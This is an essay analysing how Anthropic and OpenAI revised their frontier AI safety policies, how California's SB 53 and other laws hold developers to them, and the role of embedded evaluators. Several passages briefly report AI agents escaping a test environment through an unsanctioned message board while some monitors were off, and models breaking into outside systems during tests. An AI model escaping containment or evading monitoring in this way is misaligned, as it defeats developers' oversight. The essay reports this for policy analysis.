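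Version 2.0 also relaxed the rule for models that can copy themselves and survive independently on the internet. That ability would now prompt only more testing and faster preparation, whereas under version 1.0 it would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic also stopped having its board approve tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often. It tightened other parts of the policy by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research and requiring written reports on each model's abilities and safeguards.

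Perhaps the most important change in version 2.0 was to an escape clause in a footnote. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was on the way to causing a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that under version 2.0, Anthropic could also loosen them if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation. This broader condition could easily be met in a competitive industry, so from October 2024 the pause commitment was much weaker than most people thought. Anthropic didn't include the change to the footnote among the "most notable changes" in its changelog for version 2.0.

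In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's scaling policy added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programs, and dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic argued that thresholds don't divide neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

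### The security change of May 2025

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3. It changed one footnote about which thieves the company's security had to stop:

| | Insiders whom ASL-3 security did not have to stop |
|---|---|
| Before May 14, 2025 | Only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| From May 14, 2025 | All sophisticated insiders, and all state-compromised insiders |

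After Anthropic reworded its scaling policy, its security no longer had to hold against a skilled employee who decided to steal the model for personal reasons.

Anthropic called the revision minor and gave a substantive reason for it. The biological danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. They would more likely get one through a jailbreak (a way of tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards) than from an employee who stole the weights, and few employees could steal them anyway. Anthropic was mostly worried that models that automate AI research might sabotage the company's work, which they could do without being stolen.

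This argument is sensible, but it doesn't depend on any facts that Anthropic could have learned only that May. The company had written the stricter wording seven months earlier, when no model needed it. Most likely, Anthropic looked closely at the requirement only when it had to meet it, and found it too hard or not worth the trouble. Evidence that its security already met the old wording on May 13 would count against this explanation.

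### How version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to another threshold. The policy required the company to write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher there. The case had to identify the main dangers of a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explain how the company had reduced them. On February 10, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

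Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that threshold along with the duty to write an affirmative case. The rewrite went much further:

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Do not train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, subject to the escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
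| Protection against theft by states | Expected at ASL-4 | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Affirmative case at the entry-level threshold | A "strong argument" for safety at a higher threshold, as an industry recommendation |
| Plans for future safeguards | Standards for later safety levels, mostly undefined | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals and dates |
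| Overall assessment of risk | Reports on abilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Outside review of the assessment | Outside expert input | Full review required for the most capable models if the public report omits important information |

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that models crossing its thresholds would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

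Governments had not responded as Anthropic hoped, and some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited research by RAND, whose highest security level is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND considered that level "currently not possible" and thought it would likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

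Anthropic argued mainly that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. In the policy, the company concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". It therefore dropped the commitment because of a conflict it expected, before anyone could see how it would act when the conflict came.

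The old escape clause already covered a careless rival, so Anthropic could have kept the commitment and used the clause when needed. Williams and Freund considered this option and thought it would have tempted the company to claim that its model added little danger even when it added a lot. But using the clause would also have required Anthropic to announce that it was lowering its safeguards and explain why. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with the lower safeguards and promises to raise them only in certain circumstances, so it can keep them low without announcing anything.

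### The commitments about competitors

Anthropic promises to do more only in narrow circumstances, and the two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.4, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or whose work has probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic must have | What it must do |
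|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead with a highly capable model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at or near this level is careful | Strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
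| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Strong evidence of both facts | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Anthropic is in a close race with at least one careless competitor | None specified | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic's list leaves out the close race in the last row, even though the company says it expects that situation. The commitment to delay while ahead also doesn't guarantee enough time. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and needs seven months to make its model safe. It must hold the model back until its lead is gone, but may then proceed with at least three months of safety work unfinished.

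Anthropic also judges whether the evidence is clear or strong enough, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so. Competitors have good reasons to keep their safeguards secret, so even an honest company might rarely find that either commitment to delay applies.

The threshold for a highly capable model has also become harder to reach. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." In April, Anthropic explained that this meant twice as much progress overall, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that the actual pace of progress must double. For example, if other causes would have halved the pace and AI assistance doubled it, the pace would stay the same and this part of the test would not be met. A model could still cross the threshold if it could replace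 the research staff. Anthropic said, plausibly, that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", but both clarifications made a compulsory delay less likely.

### The charge of a broken promise

Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research institute GovAI, give the more favorable reading. They found that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The company kept its ASL-3 protections and now promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did, but it weakened its commitment to stronger safeguards in the future.

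Their first reaction was rather negative. They came to prefer an honest statement of what the company would do over a promise it would not keep, and they valued the openness of the Risk Reports. The end of the pause commitment troubled them less than it did others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

Others complained that Anthropic had made the commitment look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund agree that many readers took it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has acknowledged that its biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

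Anthropic did not break its pause commitment, if breaking it means doing what it forbids. The company changed the policy beforehand, through the policy's own amendment procedure, and nobody has shown that it released a model that the old text would have stopped. But a pause commitment is useful to outsiders only if the company will not withdraw it when a pause becomes likely. People had also relied on the commitment. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Anyone who turned down another job because of the pause commitment has a fair complaint.

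Williams and Freund also suggest inexpensive commitments that Anthropic could have added without risking its competitive position. It could have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level. None of these would have required Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued, so competition does not explain why Anthropic left them out.

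### What the directors and trustees did

Anthropic has published its reasons for version 3.0, but its announcement and changelog do not include how the directors voted, whether any objected, or what the trustees advised. Their review may have strengthened the draft or left it unchanged.

The timing made close scrutiny less likely, because in February 2026 the Trust had only three members, one of whom had joined a month earlier, and it had not yet elected a majority of the board. The trustees gained their powers over outside review two months later, in version 3.2. They may have asked for these powers during the consultation, which would mean that the consultation had some effect. A dated memo from the trustees would show whether they did.

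### What Anthropic added and removed

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since version 1.0. Its changelog and the texts themselves allow a rough count of what became stricter and what became looser:

| Version | Main additions | Main relaxations |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI research; reports on abilities and safeguards | Less frequent testing; broader escape clause |
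| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for help to state weapons programs | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports; roadmap; some outside review | No general promise to pause; weaker commitments on future security |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Explicit freedom to pause at any time | Narrower reading of the threshold for automated research |
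| 3.2, April 2026 | Trustees' powers over outside review | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new biological weapons covers less extreme disasters | The same threshold demands more of the model |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Fewer employees see the unredacted report; narrower threshold for automated research |

Seven of the eight revisions relaxed something and seven added something, so the policy did not simply get weaker. But the more serious relaxations concern the safeguards Anthropic must have and when it must stop, while nearly everything it has added since May 2025 concerns what it must disclose and who may look at it.

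Anthropic has already loosened some of the newer disclosure rules. In version 3.0, it promised to share the unredacted Risk Report with all staff who had regular security clearance. In version 3.4, it promises to share it with at least 200 employees and give the rest a lightly redacted version, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. In February, the policy called for "separate internal reviewers" to critique each report, but by July it only required the company to ask for internal feedback. These changes are small, and a company with thousands of employees has to worry about leaks. Still, Anthropic had offered wide internal readership as a safeguard against misleading public reports.

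The roadmap has a better record so far. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals public targets rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to make them easier just because it is failing to meet them. The policy's amendment clause contains no such rule. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward program combined, and met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Another goal it met early, launching ambitious security research projects, was less demanding, since launching a project is much easier than getting a result from it. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

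This count covers only one company and gives a change of wording the same weight as the loss of the pause commitment. Comparing successive versions of all 12 companies' policies would show whether Anthropic's pattern is typical. A careful comparison would also record whether each relaxation came shortly before a model that the old rule would have delayed.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) presents the change as a sign of growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

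OpenAI attached conditions to loosening its safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger in the world has really changed, and judge that loosening them would not meaningfully add to that danger. It must also publicly admit the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Announcing the change is valuable because it lets outsiders challenge the decision. Keeping ahead of the rival is worth less, since the clause applies only when that rival is careless.

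Under OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's commitments, one careless developer could release both companies from part of their rules. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic are both careful, and a third developer releases a highly capable model with hardly any safeguards. OpenAI could then loosen its requirements. Anthropic would no longer have to match its careful competitors, because that commitment applies only if every competitor at this level is careful. Neither company would have to use this freedom, and each would keep some minimum protections, but either could use it and still truthfully say that it was following its policy.

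### A Critical model without a finished rule

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a High model needs safeguards by the time it is released, but a Critical model needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published that year, noted that the company had not yet figured out how to respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI committed to halting development of any model that reached that level until it had worked out a response.

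The question became practical on the night of August 6, 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The post also described the stronger safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers two days later.

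OpenAI therefore wrote the safeguards for the Critical level when it already had a Critical model it wanted to sell. This timing had some merit, because people who have tested a dangerous model know better what will contain it than people guessing a year earlier, and OpenAI did interrupt some of its work on Astra that August. But a company writing a standard for a finished model is unlikely to write one that the model fails. The standard would have been more convincing if somebody outside the company had set it, or if OpenAI had published it before it knew how Astra performed.

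The rewritten framework that OpenAI promised in August does not seem to have appeared by early December. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI describes new safety reviews and closer monitoring, but no new version of the framework. Some of these practices, such as training frontier models without live internet access, look stricter than the 2025 text. Until OpenAI adds them to the framework, it can drop them without even following its amendment procedure.

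Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to meet a high standard that neither had defined. Anthropic removed its promise before it applied to any model. OpenAI kept its promise and then decided what would satisfy it, which at least produced a public designation and some delay.

### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

Anthropic held back some of its work several times in 2026, after giving up its promise to do so. At the end of August, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By then, its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

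Anthropic announced further measures on November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading. It delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

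Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect its weights from theft. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays costly, but he gave no figure in the published accounts. The company had a strong commercial reason to keep going because its new stockholders had just seen its value fall from about $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion.

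Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on later ones. It intends the wait to limit how fast AI systems can improve their own successors. Two weeks is short, but because the period is fixed, someone who can see how the company uses its models can easily check whether it waited.

These pauses are good evidence that a developer will sometimes stop without being forced to. They are weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do under more pressure. Its competitor OpenAI was also holding models back that autumn, so Anthropic gave up less by stopping than it would have if OpenAI had continued. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and the standard for ending it. If its leaders decide in January that the work is good enough, no published rule requires the directors, the trustees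 or an outside assessor to agree.

Amodei calls the steps voluntary and hopes to formalize them over time. If Anthropic wrote the 14-day wait into its scaling policy, only the directors could remove it, which would be a modest improvement. In its October roadmap, Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

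In the November essay, Amodei also made a promise much like the one Anthropic had withdrawn in February. He believes that AI can be built safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei gives no reason to think the company would notice that it could not build AI safely, or would then stop. The old policy had at least named thresholds and tests that outsiders could use to check the company's conduct. The new promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and Amodei could withdraw it without asking the board.

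## Laws and outside reviewers that hold a developer to its own policy

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a large AI developer to write and follow a safety policy. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A company that breaks its own policy now risks a lawsuit from the state as well as bad publicity, though the company still writes the policy and can change it.

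### The duty to follow one's own text

The act's main duties apply to a company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally.

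For each subject, the company only has to describe its approach. The act sets no danger threshold or minimum safeguard, and nobody outside the company has to approve what it writes. The California Legislature's analysis called this a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, the bill on the same subject that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

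The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model counts only if it subverted the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face attack fit neither description. The state might have replied that the agents were subverting controls in this sense when they used an unsanctioned message board to get out of their test environment.

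Under SB 53, a company that breaks its framework, misses a required report or makes a forbidden false statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The act doesn't define a single violation, so a court could impose a much larger sum by counting each day or each model separately. The penalty is the only remedy SB 53 provides for a broken framework, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Attorney General Rob Bonta's November suit against OpenAI relies on other state laws, under which he is also seeking an injunction.

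### How a developer can weaken the text

SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It doesn't have to warn anyone before making the change, and no one is responsible for judging whether the justification is good.

If a framework requires outside testing before release and the testers need another month, the company could drop the requirement on June 1, release the model on June 10 and publish its reasons on June 30. On a plain reading of the act, it would have followed its framework throughout. Anthropic's own policy is stricter on this point because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

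The act therefore makes removing a safety rule somewhat more public, and makes it riskier for a company to ignore a rule that is still in place. It doesn't delay the removal of a rule or require anyone else's consent to it.

A developer could probably use the act to bind itself more tightly. The company must describe in its framework how it will update the framework, and it must comply with what it has written. If it promised to give 90 days' notice before weakening any safeguard or changing the notice requirement itself, doing either without notice would be a violation. This works like a supermajority clause that can only be amended by a supermajority. The penalty would still be small, but someone would have the right to sue.

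The duty to have a framework at all is harder to remove. California's legislature would have to repeal it, or Congress would have to override it. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

### OpenAI's second rulebook

A law that requires developers to keep their safety promises also gives them a reason to make fewer. A company that promises outside testing of every major model breaks the law if it misses one, while a company that says it "may" seek outside testing can hardly break that promise, even if it never does so. A developer that describes its practices precisely therefore runs a greater legal risk than an equally careful one that describes them vaguely.

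OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, "to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

Not For Private Gain calls this document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still uses, and lists four commitments that it thinks OpenAI left out. The two texts compare as follows:

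| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | OpenAI halts development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards | No such rule, though OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, "when available and feasible" | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
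| Safety Advisory Group | Approves descriptions of the dangers, and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are enough | Makes recommendations that inform OpenAI's justification for accepting a risk |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers major internal agents, and Critical models during development | Covers mainly released models, and internal ones "in some cases" |

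The critics are right about the first and last rows, which matter most. The Frontier Governance Framework's top tier for cyberattack describes almost the same abilities as the Critical level, so Astra would presumably belong in it. But reaching that tier has no special consequence under the framework. If OpenAI had kept developing Astra without specifying safeguards for it, the company would have broken the Preparedness Framework, but it is unclear whether it would also have broken the text that California can enforce.

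The other two differences are smaller than they appear in the list. OpenAI had already qualified its promise of outside testing so heavily in 2025 that it could usually decline such testing. The advisory group has a larger role in the older document, but the chief executive could overrule it under both documents.

The newer document is also broader in some ways. It defines an incident as severe if it could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework, though it describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. It also has no clause that loosens safeguards when a rival is careless. "Watered-down" therefore fairly describes what OpenAI must do about a dangerous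 model, but not the range of harms OpenAI must consider.

Keeping two documents is defensible, because if everything OpenAI wrote about safety became enforceable, its lawyers might cut the Preparedness Framework down to the legal minimum, and the public would lose the more ambitious text. But keeping them separate leaves the ambitious text almost as easy to abandon as it was before the law. The Preparedness Framework is not OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, so the duty to publish changes and reasons within 30 days does not seem to apply to OpenAI's promised rewrite of it.

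SB 53 still covers the older document indirectly, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices." If it knowingly stopped following the Preparedness Framework but kept making that claim, the attorney general could sue. That would be harder than proving that OpenAI had skipped a required step, because he would have to show that the public had been misled.

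The newer document is only slightly harder to change than the older one. Executives or the advisory group can propose an update, and OpenAI's legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring the committee's approval.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, has already raised the question of what it means for a developer to comply with its own policy. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the system card. Not For Private Gain reports that some critics think the release violated California's AI safety laws.

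OpenAI had not yet published the Frontier Governance Framework, so the claim only makes sense if the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legally binding text that February. The best support for the claim is the entry for models with High cyber ability, which requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses such a model internally on a large scale.

OpenAI has a possible answer in the same entry, which explains the danger by describing models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI can argue that only models with both abilities need the extra safeguards. The critics can reply that the column listing the safeguards contains no such condition. The critics' reading of that column is more natural, but OpenAI's better fits the reason given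 for the rule.

Before SB 53, OpenAI could have settled the matter by announcing which reading it preferred. Under the act, the attorney general can ask a judge to interpret an ambiguous safety rule. But he has to sue first, and he may not think a dispute over two columns of a table is worth a case with a $1 million penalty.

The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent requirement for High cyber models, so the same argument would be much harder to make about a model released after May. OpenAI may have left the requirement out because it wanted a shorter document that also suited European rules. Internal drafts would show whether the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint influenced that decision.

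### Employees who report a violation

The attorney general will often need an employee to report that a company has broken its framework. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports.

An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence.

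However, these protections cover only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who finds a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees must also report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a suitable role with authority to investigate, and not to journalists or outside evaluators alone. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October would therefore be protected only if they had reported to someone on that list.

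Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them. These rules partly close the gap in Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier procedures, since a company can no longer quietly abolish its channel, but they don't oblige anyone to delay a release.

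### Laws that add an outsider

SB 53 lets the developer decide whether to hire outside assessors. The developer also chooses and pays them, and can replace them. It only has to describe its approach to using them and disclose how far they were involved. Other laws go further by giving someone other than the developer a part in the review.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits from 2028, so a developer cannot respond to a bad report by going without an auditor. But the strength of such an audit depends on who appoints the auditor. In ordinary financial audits, the company hires and pays its auditor, which gives an auditor who hopes to keep the work some reason to be lenient. Letting a public agency assign the auditor, or requiring the company to explain a dismissal, would reduce this problem.

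New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it relies mostly on developers' own published safety policies and reports to the state rather than on audits. A developer cannot choose or dismiss the officials who enforce the act, but they see mainly what the developer reports unless they investigate.

The European Union has the strongest powers of the three. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It has been able to use these powers since August 2026. The developer cannot choose or dismiss the Commission's experts. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue every quarter for a year, 3% would be about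 $2 billion, enough to matter in a decision about a release.

The Commission needs people who understand the models to use this power well, and it will be reluctant to withdraw a product that European companies rely on. A model used only in California may also be outside its reach. OpenAI assigns responsibility for the European code to an Irish subsidiary. The subsidiary's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes, but the teams that train the models are mostly elsewhere.

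Anthropic supported the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to The Decoder. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now considers transparency laws insufficient. In a June 2026 essay, he cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had upended cybersecurity, as proof that AI models had global strategic consequences. He wants qualified third parties to test models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. He compares models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they carry passengers.

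Such an agency would bind Anthropic's competitors too, which would answer the company's main argument for dropping its pause commitment. It would also be very hard for any one developer to remove. Critics usually object that it might be slow, lack the expertise, or come to depend on the largest companies for advice and set rules that suit them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Without waiting for such a law, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to bring evaluators into their companies. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

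Outside testers had often seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally. Safety also depends on procedures that testers can't judge from the model alone, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use. The Hugging Face attack supports both points, since the agents escaped during testing and some monitors were not running. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound and doesn't depend on trusting Apollo.

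Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. METR may then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. This right is valuable because a company that redacts too much can expect the evaluator to object publicly.

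UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that most evaluators will get less:

| Anthropic's level | Access | Permission needed to publish | Named example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow reviews | Yes | SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit |
| Middle | More information | No | None |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | No, apart from limited redactions | METR |

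Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. METR has similar access, but its position is less secure because a bank cannot dismiss its inspectors. Anthropic chose METR and does not appear to have promised it a fixed term or a notice period. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers, so unless a contract prevents it, the company could end the arrangement within hours.

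If Anthropic removed METR shortly after a critical report, METR could say so publicly, and customers and regulators would conclude that the report was the reason. Reducing METR's access gradually would be less conspicuous. The company could move important discussions to channels METR's team cannot see, or lose the employees who were most willing to talk to the team. OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact in October. Whatever the reason, this shows how much an outside reviewer can depend on one employee.

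Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The financial condition doesn't rule out a fee, but a large one would be difficult to justify. The operational condition is harder to meet, because an organization that studies frontier models needs developers to give it access. If disputes with Anthropic and OpenAI led both to withdraw access, an evaluator would have much less to study.

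The trustees have the right to approve outside reviewers of a Risk Report, so Anthropic's management does not choose them alone. But neither that right nor METR's access lets a reviewer stop a release.

OpenAI's four November agreements seem to give the organizations less access than METR has at Anthropic. OpenAI selected the organizations and does not appear to have guaranteed any of them a term. But having four agreements makes the arrangement harder to end quietly, because OpenAI would have to drop all the organizations or explain why it kept the others. Schelling's advice to make a bet with many people works on the same principle.

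Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A company could apparently keep this pledge by working with either, but an auditor might only check whether the company followed its own procedures, while an evaluator would test whether the model was dangerous.

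NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory could therefore replace a demanding reviewer with an easier one, or leave the accord, without a penalty under it. The president might object, and he has many ways to pressure a company that sells to the government. But he had promised that week never to "stifle" AI, so a developer could reasonably doubt that he would punish it for moving too fast.

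Developers could make evaluators' rights more secure without a new law. If Anthropic described METR's access and publication rights in its SB 53 framework, it would have to honor them until it changed the framework, then publish its reasons within 30 days of the change. If it locked METR out without changing the framework, California could sue.

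## Older attempts by companies to bind themselves

Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements are too new to show how such checks work over time, but other companies tried similar ones earlier. Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker, kept an independent board when the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000. Meta pays for an outside board that can overrule its decisions about what people may post. DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, spent years asking Google for legal independence. In Denmark, nonprofit foundations control several large companies, and one has controlled the brewer Carlsberg for more than a century.

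### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Unilever (2000) valued its purchase of Ben & Jerry's at $326 million. Ben & Jerry's was well known for its political campaigns and had sales of $237 million the year before. Its founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, said they would have preferred to stay independent but hoped the company's social mission would grow inside Unilever (Food Online, 2000).

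The merger agreement, which Cohen (2022) later filed in court, created a board of eleven. Seven were independent directors who nominated their own successors. Unilever had to elect their nominees, and it could remove an independent director only if a majority of them asked it to in writing. The agreement divided the main powers between the board and Unilever:

| Subject | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
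| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The board could block the chief executive to protect the brand's integrity |
| Appointing and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of the board |
| Annual business plan | Unilever, if it could not agree with the board |
| Charitable contributions, at least $1.1 million a year | The board allocated them, but after ten years the payments could stop if Unilever reasonably found the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's work unacceptable |

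The agreement also specified who could sue over which promise. A director could sue over the rules on appointing and removing directors. Two named individuals, acting together, could enforce promises about jobs, wages and a fund for small suppliers, and Unilever would pay their reasonable legal costs. But nobody outside the contracting parties received a right to enforce the clauses on the social mission and the brand. The parties were a Unilever subsidiary, a shell company it had set up for the deal, and Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever was about to own. Food Online had described a broader right, reporting that two directors could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it violated the agreement.

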